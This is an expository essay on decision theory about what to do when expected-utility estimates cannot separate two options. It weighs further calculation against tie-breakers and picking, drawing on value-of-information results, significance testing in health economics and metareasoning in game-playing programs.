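# When Expected-Utility Estimates Cannot Separate the Options: Calculate Further or Break the Tie

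## The choice between more calculation and a tie-breaker

In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, an agent should take the option whose possible results are best on average, weighted by probability. Working out that average takes time and effort, and people often reach a point where two options look about equally good and their estimates are too rough to separate them. They can then calculate further, let a less important preference decide, or just pick one. How to choose among these is a question about bounded rationality, a field that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* distinguishes by its departure from the perfectly rational, perfectly informed chooser of economic models.

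### Expected utility

To find an option's expected utility, one lists the outcomes it might have, multiplies the utility of each outcome (a number for how good it is) by its probability given that option, and adds up the products:

EU(a) = Pr(O₁ | a) × U(O₁) + Pr(O₂ | a) × U(O₂) + …

Fred Feldman's *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (2006) illustrates the expected-utility calculation with a medical case due to Frank Jackson. Dr. Jill can prescribe drug A, drug B, drug C or nothing. B is certain to cure her patient with some unpleasant side effects (worth 75). Of A and C, one would cure him completely (worth 100) and the other would kill him (worth −100), but she cannot tell which is which. Doing nothing is worth −50. A and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. B has only one possible outcome, so its expected utility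 is 75. B therefore has the highest expected utility, even though Dr. Jill knows that one of the other two drugs would do the patient more good.

Utilities come from preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1. If this person is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so Amsterdam could equally be set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, which would give Bangkok a utility of 4. A difference of ten units is therefore large or small only relative to something else on the same scale, such as the disutility of an hour's work.

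### The ideal Bayesian, the bounded agent and the estimate

Much of the theory describes an imaginary agent, the ideal Bayesian, whose credences (degrees of belief, written as probabilities) are precise and consistent with one another. This agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and always maximizes expected utility. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates how far real people are from this ideal with an offer of £100 for finding the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. A person would almost certainly fail, although the answer (181 and 457) follows from arithmetic that the person already accepts. Two ideal Bayesians playing chess only to win would know the result of perfect play in advance, so they would agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move.

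A bounded agent, by contrast, has limited time, memory and computing power. Every person and every machine is bounded, and even a small set of opinions can exceed these limits. Schwarz imagines a robot that has opinions about just fifty independent propositions. Without simplifying assumptions, a complete set of credences would need a probability for every combination of true and false among the fifty, which is about 1.1 quadrillion numbers.

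A bounded agent's estimate of an option's expected utility can differ from the expected utility itself. An earlier version of Schwarz's chapter, *Bounded Rationality*, gives an example. Someone is about to roll three dice and lets you choose between winning £1,000 if the total is at least 10 and winning £1,000 if all three numbers are different. You know everything relevant about dice, yet you probably need a while to choose. Of the 216 equally likely rolls, 135 total at least 10 and 120 show three different numbers, so the chances are 62.5 and 55.6 percent, and the expected winnings are £625 and £556. Those figures followed from your beliefs before you counted anything, but at that point you had only a mistaken estimate, perhaps that each chance was about half.

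A few minutes of arithmetic would remove this uncertainty, but no amount would remove uncertainty about how the dice will land. Professional analysts face both. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) starts from the observation that limited resources leave every decision analysis imperfect, so the expected utilities it produces are subject to error.

### A criterion of right choice and a procedure for choosing

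Most philosophers who defend the principle of maximizing expected utility take it as a criterion of what makes a choice right, and leave open how an agent should arrive at that choice. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, drew the distinction in moral philosophy between accounts of what makes acts right and procedures for making decisions, and argued that practical difficulties in applying an account of the first kind do not refute it. Schwarz applies the same thought to ordinary choice. A fielder who wants to catch a ball could try to compute its trajectory, but it works far better to run so that the angle to the ball stays within a certain range, a trick that Schwarz credits to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. The fielder ends up in the right place without computing any expected utilities.

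Feldman shows that the expected-utility criterion is impractical as a procedure. Dr. Jill would have to list her alternatives and every possible outcome of each, assign a value and a probability to every outcome, multiply, add and compare. Doctors in the United States can prescribe at least 24,000 drugs, in various doses and combinations. That alone gives her well over a million alternatives, each with thousands of possible outcomes, and her patient would die before she finished evaluating the first alternative.

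Philosophers turned to expected utility because nobody can tell which act will turn out best. Feldman argues that expected utility is just as hard to work out, so if its defenders fall back on rough guesses, they might as well guess directly at the best outcome. This is a harsher conclusion than that people should calculate less. Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, answers it with cases like Dr. Jill's. In her case, B is certain not to be the best, so a doctor who aims at the best outcome has to gamble on A or C, while one who aims at expected utility, however crudely, prescribes B. A rough estimate of expected utility is therefore still worth having, though Feldman is right that it remains an estimate and that the theory provides no usable method for improving it.

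Once the criterion and the procedure are separate, one can ask whether to go on calculating. On the reading that makes the principle a procedure, the question has no room to arise: the agent must carry on until the best option emerges. One might hope to settle the matter by applying the criterion to calculation itself, as one more thing an agent could do. Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, tries this and gets a startling result. Suppose an agent can go left, go right, or calculate at some cost c and then go whichever way comes out better. Let p be the probability that the calculation leads left. In simplified form,

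EU(Calculate) = p × EU(Left) + (1 − p) × EU(Right) − c.

It seems that nobody should ever calculate before choosing between two options. The expected utility of calculating first is an average of the two options' expected utilities, minus any utility lost by calculating. An average of two numbers is never greater than the larger of them, so if calculating reduces utility at all, choosing one of the options immediately has a higher expected utility. This holds only if the result of the calculation is independent of the state of the world, which is normally true because the result depends only on the agent's own probabilities and utilities.

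According to Schwarz, the argument describes an ideal Bayesian, who already knows the answer and would gain nothing from calculating. Bounded agents do not know the answer. In the dice example, someone who has no idea which condition is better, faces the offer many times and picks at random each time wins about £590 a go on average. Someone who works it out wins £625. The formula above misses this £35 difference because it treats the probability that the calculation leads left or right as unconnected to which way is better, whereas a bounded agent calculates because the two are connected.

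The drawback of this repair is that an agent who is unsure what follows from its own beliefs is not fully coherent. Schwarz points out that for such an agent, maximizing expected utility is no longer obviously the right standard, even for deciding whether to calculate. No one can say what bounded agents should do without first having a workable model of them.

### Two suppliers

In a simple model, a buyer at a manufacturing firm has to choose between two suppliers of the same part, A and B. The buyer's files hold both firms' prices, defect rates, delivery records and contract terms. Let D be the expected utility of A minus that of B, as a complete calculation from these files would give it. A positive D favours A and a negative D favours B.

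The buyer has not made the complete calculation. The buyer's belief about D is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Since the mean is 0, the estimates for the two suppliers are equal, but one supplier is probably better and the buyer cannot tell which. On this distribution, there is only about an 8 percent chance that D lies within one unit of zero, and about a one-in-three chance that the suppliers differ by more than ten units.

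The buyer could spend an hour on analysis to get an estimate of D, which would include some random error. The buyer also mildly prefers B because it is a local firm, but D covers only cost, quality and reliability. One could object that a proper utility function includes everything the buyer cares about, even local ties. The preference can serve as a tie-breaker only if the buyer keeps it separate from D, and whether an agent should do so is part of the dispute.

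An ideal Bayesian could not be in the buyer's position. If D is 4, that follows from what the buyer already believes and wants, so an ideal Bayesian would be certain of it. The buyer also gives some credence to −3 and 12, which logic rules out. The example therefore assumes that one may treat doubt about an unfinished calculation the way a statistician treats doubt about an unmeasured quantity.

Suppose D is 4, and the buyer, sensibly reluctant to spend another day on the decision, signs with B. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, would assess the choice of supplier separately from the decision to stop analysing. Signing with B was irrational, because A had the higher expected utility, but stopping may have been entirely rational, because the time and effort of thinking count when choosing how to deliberate, though not when comparing the suppliers. Weatherson would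 not call the buyer irrational on either count. On this view the rational choice is the best one available to someone short of both information and computing power, so a choice can be rational without having the highest expected utility. The disagreement affects whether the buyer deserves praise or blame, but it matters much less to the buyer deciding what to do, since both philosophers consider the time analysis takes relevant to whether to continue it.

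### Calculate, use the local preference, or pick

One reason to calculate further is that the buyer's equal estimates, with a standard deviation of 10, leave plenty of room for an expensive mistake, which an hour's analysis might reveal. Feldman, though sceptical, accepts that calculating makes sense when there are only a few alternatives, the relevant figures are available and the decision isn't urgent. The buyer has two alternatives and a full set of records. Higher stakes also justify more calculation, so a contract for several years' supply warrants more than a box of samples. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes computer systems that make the same adjustment, using a separate process to choose how precisely to compute.

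Letting the local preference decide is quicker. On the buyer's present figures, B is no worse a bet than A, so choosing B gives up nothing the buyer can currently identify, and it satisfies a preference that a coin toss would satisfy only half the time. A commenter on *VNM expected utility theory* (Academian, 2010) made roughly this case in an exchange about socks and immortality. The reply was that an agent who can still think harder about the important thing should do so. The same reply could be made to the buyer, since B may look much worse than A after the analysis, even though it is as good a bet now.

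Picking means taking one supplier without any reason to prefer it. This can be useful even to a buyer who prefers B, because the preference may be one the buyer ought not to act on, for example if the firm forbids favouring local businesses. Picking is also useful because sometimes any further thought, even about tie-breakers, would take more time and effort than it could be worth. Thorstad imagines a shopper who could spend half an hour finding the best artisanal vinegar on a shelf, but would do better to grab any affordable bottle with the right flavour. Weatherson gives the example of cans of chickpeas. No two are exactly alike, and each small flaw, such as a tiny dent or a slightly faded label, changes the expected utility by a minute amount. Finding the best can would take more effort than the improvement is worth, so the shopper should take one that is within reach and not obviously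 damaged.

Weatherson also notes that a person may know that several options have exactly the same expected utility and still not know what to do, so they may have to pick one. Feldman recommends picking more or less at random when the outcomes are probably small and close in value, the evidence is scanty, and there is no expert to ask. The chickpeas fit that description well, but the supply contract fits it badly, since the buyer has good records and sees a one-in-three chance that the options differ by more than ten units. Whether ten units is a lot depends on what the hour costs.

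## Finding out what kind of tie it is

The buyer's estimates for the two suppliers are equal, but the suppliers are almost certainly not equally good, because if D is normally distributed, the probability that it is exactly zero is zero. So when the buyer can't separate A from B, the problem is in the estimates. It could be any of several problems, which call for different responses.

In an exact tie, the agent's figures for the two options are equal. Two tickets in a fair raffle are the clearest example. No further calculation would favour either ticket, so any advantage, such as a more pleasing number, is enough to decide between them. The buyer's figures are also equal, but only because the analysis is unfinished. The buyer could use the local preference to decide today, but an hour's analysis could still change the figures substantially.

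In a noisy tie, one option has the higher estimate, but the difference is small compared with the likely error. Suppose the buyer reads one more delivery record, and the mean of D moves from 0 to 3 while the standard deviation stays at about 10. Supplier A is now ahead, although there is still a 38 percent chance that B is better. A buyer who stops here should sign with A. If the local preference is only for breaking ties, it doesn't apply, because the estimates are no longer equal.

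A comparison is indeterminate when the agent's beliefs or values do not determine whether one option is better or the two are equal. Someone torn between the military and the priesthood may know both careers well and still rank neither above the other, without thinking them equally good. Calculating further may not help, because there may be no ranking to find. A small advantage on one side also does not settle the choice, although it would settle a choice between two equally good raffle tickets.

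### Near-identical cans

Exact ties between real objects are rare, and Weatherson uses this against the usual reading of expected utility theory. In his chickpea example, the shopper, David, may take any sound can within reach, and he knows this. The theory permits this only if all those cans share the highest expected utility, and their tiny flaws make that very unlikely. Weatherson concludes that the theory is false if it requires people to take the option with the highest expected utility on the facts readily available to them.

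A strict maximizer could answer that only one can is the right choice, and that taking another is a mistake too small to mention. That is consistent, but it implies that nearly every shopper chooses wrongly nearly every time. It is also bad advice, because looking for the best can every time would predictably leave David worse off. Weatherson cites psychological studies in which people who habitually seek the best option are less happy with what they choose, but warns that the effect disappears when people are classified differently. The argument doesn't depend on those studies, because the effort of searching is enough to leave David worse off.

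A better defense of expected utility includes the time and effort of choosing in the utilities. David can grab a can within reach, or he can inspect the whole shelf and take the best. If inspecting would get him a can worth 0.001 units more but use up one unit's worth of time and effort, grabbing has the higher expected utility by 0.999 units. David then no longer has to count as irrational for grabbing a can, although inspecting the shelf would still be irrational under the theory.

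Weatherson accepts much of this, and adds that a rational agent can respond to the time and effort that choosing takes without first calculating how much to calculate. He objects to the demand that David rank the cans, and anyone who replies that ranking them isn't worth the effort has dropped that demand too. That reply explains why David may ignore a difference between the cans that probably exists, but it doesn't make them equal.

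The rest of David's shopping shows how far this permission extends. He opens the egg carton before buying it, because cracked eggs are fairly common and looking takes a second. He reads the date on the milk, because neighbouring bottles in his shop can differ by ten days. He does not worry that milk well within its date has gone off, because he cannot open the bottle to find out. All three items cost the same, so the money he would lose on a bad one does not explain why he checks some and not others. Whether to check depends on how likely and how bad a mistake would be, compared with the time and effort of checking. By that standard, choosing between the suppliers is much more like buying eggs than buying chickpeas.

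### An insignificant difference is still a difference

One might define a tie as a difference that is not statistically significant. The usual test computes a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the two options did not differ. By convention, a difference is significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Under this definition, the buyer's three-unit lead for A, with an error of ten units, would be ignored, and the buyer could decide by the local preference.

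The health economist Karl Claxton rejected this use of significance tests in *The irrelevance of inference* (1999). According to Dakin and Wordsworth's summary in *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*, he argued that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit (the value of the health it brings, minus its cost), whether or not the difference is significant. Uncertainty bears mainly on what research to do next. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*, a 2020 blog post, gives the reasons. The service has to provide one treatment or the other and cannot put off the decision. A mistake in one direction is as bad as the same mistake in the other. It also doesn't matter which treatment is current practice, whereas a significance test retains one hypothesis unless the evidence against it is strong.

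Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, give the example of a statistician who cares only about catching a train. On past data, the downtown bus reaches the station in time on 70 percent of trips and the crosstown bus on 67 percent, with a p-value of 0.6. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the statistician should still take the downtown bus, and should do so even if its lead were only half a percentage point. The only alternative is to ignore the data and toss a coin. After the trip, it might be worth collecting more bus times.

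For an agent with precise credences, the reason is simple arithmetic. The expected gain from choosing A over B is the mean of D:

EU(A) − EU(B) = E(D).

The standard deviation of D does not affect which option the buyer should choose now. If the mean is 3, choosing A is worth three units more on average, whether the standard deviation is 1 or 100. This holds even if the buyer dislikes risk, because D is measured in utility, which should already reflect how the buyer feels about good and bad outcomes. The standard deviation matters a great deal to the separate decision of whether to keep analysing. Sculpher and Claxton also separate these decisions in *Establishing the Cost Effectiveness of New Pharmaceuticals under Conditions of Uncertainty*, asking first whether a drug is cost-effective on present evidence and then whether more research on it would be cost-effective.

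Treating an insignificant difference as a tie can reverse a decision. Dakin and Wordsworth reanalysed a Scottish trial in which couples with unexplained infertility received either intrauterine insemination, which places sperm directly in the womb, or no active treatment. Insemination led to about six more live births per 100 women, with a p-value of 0.09. Under an older method called cost-minimisation, an analyst who finds no significant difference in effect treats the effects as equal and breaks the tie by recommending the cheaper option, which here is no treatment. But insemination cost £5,604 per extra birth, and people in surveys valued a birth at £10,000 or more. At £10,000, insemination had an expected net benefit of £239 per couple. The 28 percent chance that it was the worse choice is a good reason to consider another trial, but not to choose the option with the lower expected value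 in the meantime.

Insisting on significance can also make the agent wait a very long time. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical model for predicting prostate cancer, tested on 600 patients, that would spare a net nine men in every 100 an unpleasant biopsy. At a commonly used risk threshold, the p-value is 0.058. A study with a reasonable chance of reaching significance at that threshold would need four or five times as many patients, and at some other thresholds even 250,000 would be too few.

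The mean in this argument has to be the agent's considered estimate, which may differ from the figure that a study produces. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, works through the case of a company that can adopt an innovation for $10,000. Before any test, its belief about the benefit is a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $100,000. It then runs an experiment with a standard error of s. Since the company started out expecting no benefit, it should pull the experimental result towards zero, and the noisier the experiment, the harder it should pull. It should adopt the innovation only if the measured benefit exceeds

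$10,000 × (1 + (s / $100,000)²).

With a standard error of $10,000, the measured benefit must exceed $10,100 to justify the innovation's $10,000 price. With a standard error of $100,000, the threshold is $20,000, so a measured benefit of $15,000 is not enough, because it falls to $7,500 after the adjustment. A common significance rule, which accepts only results of at least two standard errors, would require $200,000 in that case. The same rule can also be too lenient, since a measured benefit of $5,000 with a standard error of $1,000 is highly significant but only half the innovation's price. Gelman shows that a significance threshold would make sense only for someone who cared about being right but not about how much was at stake, and so valued a gain of a billion dollars the same as a gain of 50 cents.

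One of the good objections to Claxton's rule comes from his own work. In *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011) advised NICE, the body that assesses treatments for Britain's National Health Service, on when to approve a new treatment. They concluded that cost-effectiveness on current evidence is necessary for approval but not sufficient. Approval may commit money that the service cannot get back, and it may prevent further research, because some trials cannot go ahead once a treatment is in general use. In such cases, it can be better to offer the treatment only to patients in a study.

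Dakin and Wordsworth give a case where such caution seems right. In a trial of nasal steroids for children with glue ear, steroids cost £347 per additional child cured, which looks like good value if a cure is worth £1,000. But the probability that steroids raised the chance of a cure at all was at most 65 percent, and steroids did worse than a placebo when the analysts measured quality of life instead of cures.

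These cases cast doubt on the assumption that the decision cannot wait. If it can, waiting is a third option and may have the highest expected utility. The comparison should therefore include waiting, but this does not turn a small difference between the other two options into a tie. The same reasoning applies if the buyer is considering a contract with a heavy cancellation fee.

Gelman also lists reasons for keeping significance tests. The most serious is that Bayesian decision analysis gives researchers many adjustable assumptions, which they could get wrong or manipulate. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, adds in a comment on Gelman's post that even calling a result inconclusive requires some threshold. A regulator judging evidence from drug companies has much more reason to want a fixed standard that nobody can adjust than a buyer working alone does. Whether an effect is genuine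 is also a different question from which supplier to use. The assumption of precise credences is a more awkward limitation. If an agent's evidence supports a set of probability functions rather than a single one, there may be no single mean to compare.

### Adding a slight benefit

Philosophers test whether two options are really equal by adding a slight benefit to one of them and checking whether that makes it preferable. If it does not, the options were not equal.

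The test follows from what equality means. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield count two options as equal in value when neither is better than the other and both compare in the same way with everything else. Anything better than one is therefore better than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a choice between the military and the priesthood. Suppose that someone has no preference between the two careers, and the military then offers a slightly higher salary.

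1. Assume that the original military career and the priesthood are equal in value.
2. The military career with the higher salary is better than the original military career.
3. Whatever is better than one of two equal options is better than the other, so the better-paid military career is also better than the priesthood.

But the person may still have no preference, and may find it absurd that a small rise should decide what they do with their life. If so, the conclusion is false for this person. The second step is hard to deny, so we have to reject the assumption of equality. Bales and colleagues find the same pattern in trivial choices. Someone who cannot decide between bowling and a picnic may remain undecided after learning that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. People often call themselves "indifferent" in such cases, but decision theorists reserve that word for options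 the agent considers equally good.

Philosophers disagree about what the test shows beyond a lack of equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four views. The careers may be impossible to compare, or they may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The word "better" may be too vague to apply either way. Or there may be a definite answer that the person does not know. Espinoza (2008) argues in *The small improvement argument* that the test cannot establish strict incomparability, because vagueness would produce the same result. Thomas Raleigh objects to the third step of the argument. If we instead assume that one of any two options must be better than, worse than or equal to the other, the same reactions show that preferences need not carry over from one comparison to the next. We then need an independent argument to decide which assumption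 to give up.

A bounded agent has a more ordinary reason to distrust the result. Suppose that a complete calculation would value both suppliers at exactly 40 units, but the buyer can estimate only to the nearest five. Supplier A then adds free delivery, worth half a unit. Both 40 and 40.5 round to 40, so the buyer still has no preference, and the suppliers fail the test for equality even though they were comparable and equal. Random error has much the same effect. If the buyer re-estimates both suppliers from scratch after hearing about the free delivery, and each estimate can be off by several units, the errors will hide the half-unit difference. Improvements that are each too small to notice can also add up to a large one, so an agent that ignores small differences may end up choosing in a circle.

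The buyer can avoid this false result by keeping the old estimates and adding the half-unit directly to D. If free delivery changes nothing else, a mean of 0 rises to 0.5, and A is ahead no matter how large the error is. A slight benefit always breaks an exact tie for an agent that averages over its uncertainty in this way. Such an agent could not be equally undecided before and after the salary rise, because the averages for the two careers could be equal at one salary at most. So if ignorance alone explains the person's indecision in the career case, some of that ignorance must be about what the person's own beliefs and values imply.

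Making the estimates finer can reveal this kind of ignorance. A buyer who learns to estimate to the nearest tenth of a unit will notice the free delivery. If someone has worked through the salaries, postings and daily life of both careers, and a modest pay rise in one still makes no difference, the difficulty more likely lies in their values. This evidence is not conclusive, because the person may never have formed the relevant preference. Bales and colleagues point out that a finite mind cannot hold preferences over infinitely many possible outcomes.

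| Sign | Likely kind of tie | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The figures are equal, and there is nothing left to work out | Exact tie | Let any slight benefit decide, or pick |
| The figures are equal, but the likely error is large | Exact tie in unfinished estimates | Ask whether more calculation is worth its cost; if not, let a slight benefit decide |
| One figure is higher, by less than the likely error | Noisy tie | Ask whether more calculation is worth its cost; if not, take the higher figure |
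| The options are near-duplicates, and comparing them would cost more than the best one could gain | Noisy tie with very little at stake | Take any option without an obvious defect |
| A slight benefit makes no difference until the agent makes finer estimates or adds the benefit directly to D | Estimates too coarse to show the difference | Use the improved comparison |
| A slight benefit makes no difference even after careful work on the facts | Indeterminate comparison | Do not rely on a small benefit, or on more calculation, to settle it |

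## Working out what further calculation is worth

The buyer should spend another hour on analysis if, on average, it will improve the choice of supplier by more than the hour is worth. But the buyer has to judge this before knowing what the analysis will show. Decision theorists first solved this problem for evidence, such as the result of a medical test, and then extended the solution to calculation.

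### Free evidence

The value of a piece of information is the expected utility of learning it and then choosing, minus the expected utility of choosing now. Dr. Jill can prescribe drug B, worth 75, or gamble on A or C, one of which is worth 100 and the other −100. If she learned from a perfect test which was which, she would prescribe the cure and get 100 instead of 75. The test is worth 25 units to her, and she should use it if its drawbacks amount to less than that.

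An imperfect test may be worth nothing. If it identifies the cure 80 percent of the time, following it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) = 60, which is less than that of prescribing B. She would learn a good deal about the drugs from this test, but she should prescribe B whatever the result. If the test identifies the cure 90 percent of the time, following it has an expected utility of 80, which is 5 more than that of prescribing B, so the test is worth 5 units.

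In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of an ideal Bayesian. He was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised about betting on a horse called Eclipse. A bettor can work out the probability that Eclipse will win given only that the champion jockey is riding, or given everything the bettor knows. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so it isn't obvious why the bettor should prefer the second. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs Good's answer, which has three steps:

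1. The expected utility of an act now is the average of the expected utilities it would have after each possible result, weighted by the probabilities of those results.
2. An agent that chooses now has to take the same act whatever the result would have been. The most it can expect is the highest of these averages.
3. An agent that looks first can take the best act for each result. It could still take the same act every time, so it cannot expect to do worse.

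If e₁, e₂ and so on are the possible results, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the available acts, then

Σₖ Pr(eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(aⱼ | eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Pr(eₖ) × EU(aⱼ | eₖ).

The two sides are equal if the same act would be at least as good as any other after every result, as B is with the 80 percent test. Otherwise the evidence has positive value.

Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Leonard Savage had included one in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. Torsell adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who in 1931 compared a bettor who knows more about a series of events with one who knows less. She first assumed that the bettor's probabilities match how often the events happen. She then dropped that assumption and showed that, by the bettor's own probabilities, knowing more never lowers the expected winnings. The second argument is the useful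 one for the buyer, who has only a personal estimate of D and no frequencies to check it against.

The theorem applies only when the evidence is free, gathering it does not affect how the acts turn out, and the agent has precise credences and updates them in the standard way. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" without such restrictions. In some situations, information has negative value.

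Ayer's objection to Good brings the theorem much closer to calculation. Ayer asked why people should use all the evidence they already have, since Good had shown only that they should accept new evidence when it is free. Good replied that consulting one's own records is an observation, so if consulting them is practically free, people should continue until they have used all of them. Much of the buyer's hour would be spent on this kind of observation. But the hour is not free, and some of the work would be arithmetic, which adds no information beyond what the files already imply.

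### Charging for thought

In 1968, Good suggested that a chess program could use the expected benefit of examining a line of play to decide whether to examine it. He later introduced the term "Type II rationality" for maximizing expected utility while accounting for the time and effort of thinking. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting task as an enlarged decision problem whose solution is a series of computations followed by an action.

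The computer scientists Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, turned the idea into a formula for game-playing programs. The value of a computation is the improvement it can be expected to make to the final choice, and its net value is that improvement minus its cost. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the formula for a computation about a move that is not currently the program's favourite:

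Value = ∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, taken from α to ∞.

Here α is the estimated value of the favourite, x is the value that the program might assign to the other move after the computation, and p(x) is the probability density of x. The program gains x − α if x is above α, because it switches moves, and gains nothing if x is below α, because it plays the favourite anyway. The formula averages these gains. A similar formula covers computations about the favourite itself, which can help only by showing that it is worse than the runner-up.

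Russell's program keeps performing the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive net value, then plays the move with the highest estimate. He tested it at the board game Othello against alpha-beta search, a standard method that explores every line of play to a fixed depth except those it can prove irrelevant. Against an opponent searching six moves deep, the program won six of eight games and examined about 76,000 positions to the opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are weak evidence of which program was stronger, but they show that most of the opponent's calculation was unnecessary.

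The formula also helps an agent decide what to calculate. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, imagines a chess player who favours a pawn move but is not sure of it. The player could examine that move further, study a bishop move, which is the best alternative, or look for new moves. The right choice depends on how uncertain each option is and on what other options are available.

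*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) shows this with three options. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and the third has a known value. The agent can give up 0.2 in utility to find out exactly what the first or the second is worth.

Suppose the third option is terrible. The agent would currently take the second, which is worth 1 on average. Examining the first is worth 0.25, because it has an even chance of showing that the first is better than the second by 0.5. Examining the second is worth nothing by itself, because even if it turned out to be worth only 0.25, it would still beat the first option's average of 0. Now suppose the third option is worth 1. If the second turns out badly, the agent can take the third instead, and if it turns out well, the agent gains 0.75. Examining the second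 is now worth 0.375, so it is better to start there. A buyer with a dependable third supplier might therefore have reason to investigate a different firm from a buyer without one.

### Credences about an unfinished calculation

To use Russell's formula, an agent needs probabilities for the possible results of a calculation. Savage noted in 1967 that standard theory does not allow for them. The theory requires a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π to bet on the correct digit, even if working it out would cost more than the prize.

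In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, Lipman (1999) gives a version with definite stakes. Someone can take either $100 or a box, which is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is a 1 and otherwise contains $200. Lipman supposes that the digit is not a 1, so an ideal Bayesian would take the box, certain of getting $200.

A person who does not know the digit might reasonably give each of the ten possibilities a probability of 0.1. The box is then worth $180 on average, so the person should take it if there is no time to calculate. Working out the digit would help only if it were a 1, in which case the person would switch and get $100 instead of nothing. The calculation is therefore worth 0.1 × $100 = $10, if we treat dollars as units of utility. It is worth doing only if it costs less than that, so someone with a computer should find the digit first, while someone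 with only a pencil should just take the box.

Good called such probabilities "dynamic" because they can change through thought alone. The philosopher Ian Hacking, replying to Savage, proposed that an agent's possibilities should include whatever the agent has not yet ruled out, even if it is logically impossible, so the buyer may treat D = −3 as possible until the analysis excludes it. Hacking also pointed out that scientists already reason this way. They often estimate a quantity by random simulation because an exact calculation would take too long.

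Decision theorists usually represent uncertainty by a set of possible worlds, each logically consistent. Lipman points out that the square root of 2 has the same digits in every consistent world, so the box contains $200 in all of them and the model cannot represent the person's doubt. To represent it, the theorist has to add "impossible" worlds in which the digit is different.

Adding every impossible world would cause two problems. If the person could bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, the model would need at least 100,000 states, and this supposedly limited person would have to compare far more options than before. The theory also relies on what the person would prefer after learning various things. In some impossible worlds, envelope A holds $10 more than B, B holds $10 more than C, and C holds $10 more than A, and nobody has sensible preferences about what to do after learning that.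 Lipman therefore starts from the person's preferences among ordinary options and adds only the impossible worlds needed to explain them. If someone prefers the $100, for example, the model must include a world in which the box is empty.

This shows that a theory of expected utility can include doubt about arithmetic, though Savage had suspected that including it would lead to paradox. It helps the buyer less, because it describes the credences that the buyer's preferences reveal without establishing which ones are reasonable. The buyer's own record is a better guide. If the buyer's first impressions of past suppliers typically differed from the finished analysis by about ten units, 10 is a sensible standard deviation for D.

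Good's argument carries over to calculation only if the agent's present estimate also equals the average of the estimates it might have afterwards. A buyer who expects the analysis to raise D by three units on average should raise it by three units now. An ideal Bayesian meets this condition, but a bounded agent may not. If the buyer always overrates the cheaper firm in hurried analyses, for instance, another hour of the same work may make the choice worse. The calculations that follow assume that the buyer has no such bias or has already corrected for it.

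### What a perfect calculation would be worth

Suppose the buyer could learn D exactly. Let m be the mean of the buyer's present belief about D and s its standard deviation. The buyer currently favours A if m is positive and B if m is negative, and learning D helps only if its sign turns out to be the opposite of m's. With a normal distribution for p(x), Russell's formula becomes

Value of a perfect calculation = s × [φ(z) − z × Φ(−z)], where z = |m| / s.

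Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(−z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −z. The ratio z is the favourite's lead in standard deviations. The value of a perfect calculation equals the chance that the favourite is the worse supplier, multiplied by the average loss when it is.

| Mean of D | Standard deviation | Chance that the favourite is worse | Average loss if it is | Value of a perfect calculation |
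|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 7.98 | 3.99 |
| 5 | 10 | 31% | 6.4 | 1.98 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.3% | 3.7 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

In the rows where the mean is 0, the buyer has no favourite, and the figures apply to whichever supplier the buyer would have picked. The buyer in the original example is in the first row, where a perfect calculation would be worth 3.99 units, so no analysis can be worth more than that in advance. If an hour costs 5 units, the buyer should choose a supplier now, but if it costs 0.2 units, there may be a good case for continuing. This upper limit is a useful first test because it requires no assumptions about how good the analysis would be. With a 20-unit lead, for example, even a perfect answer is worth only 0.08 units, so an hour that costs 0.2 units is not worth spending.

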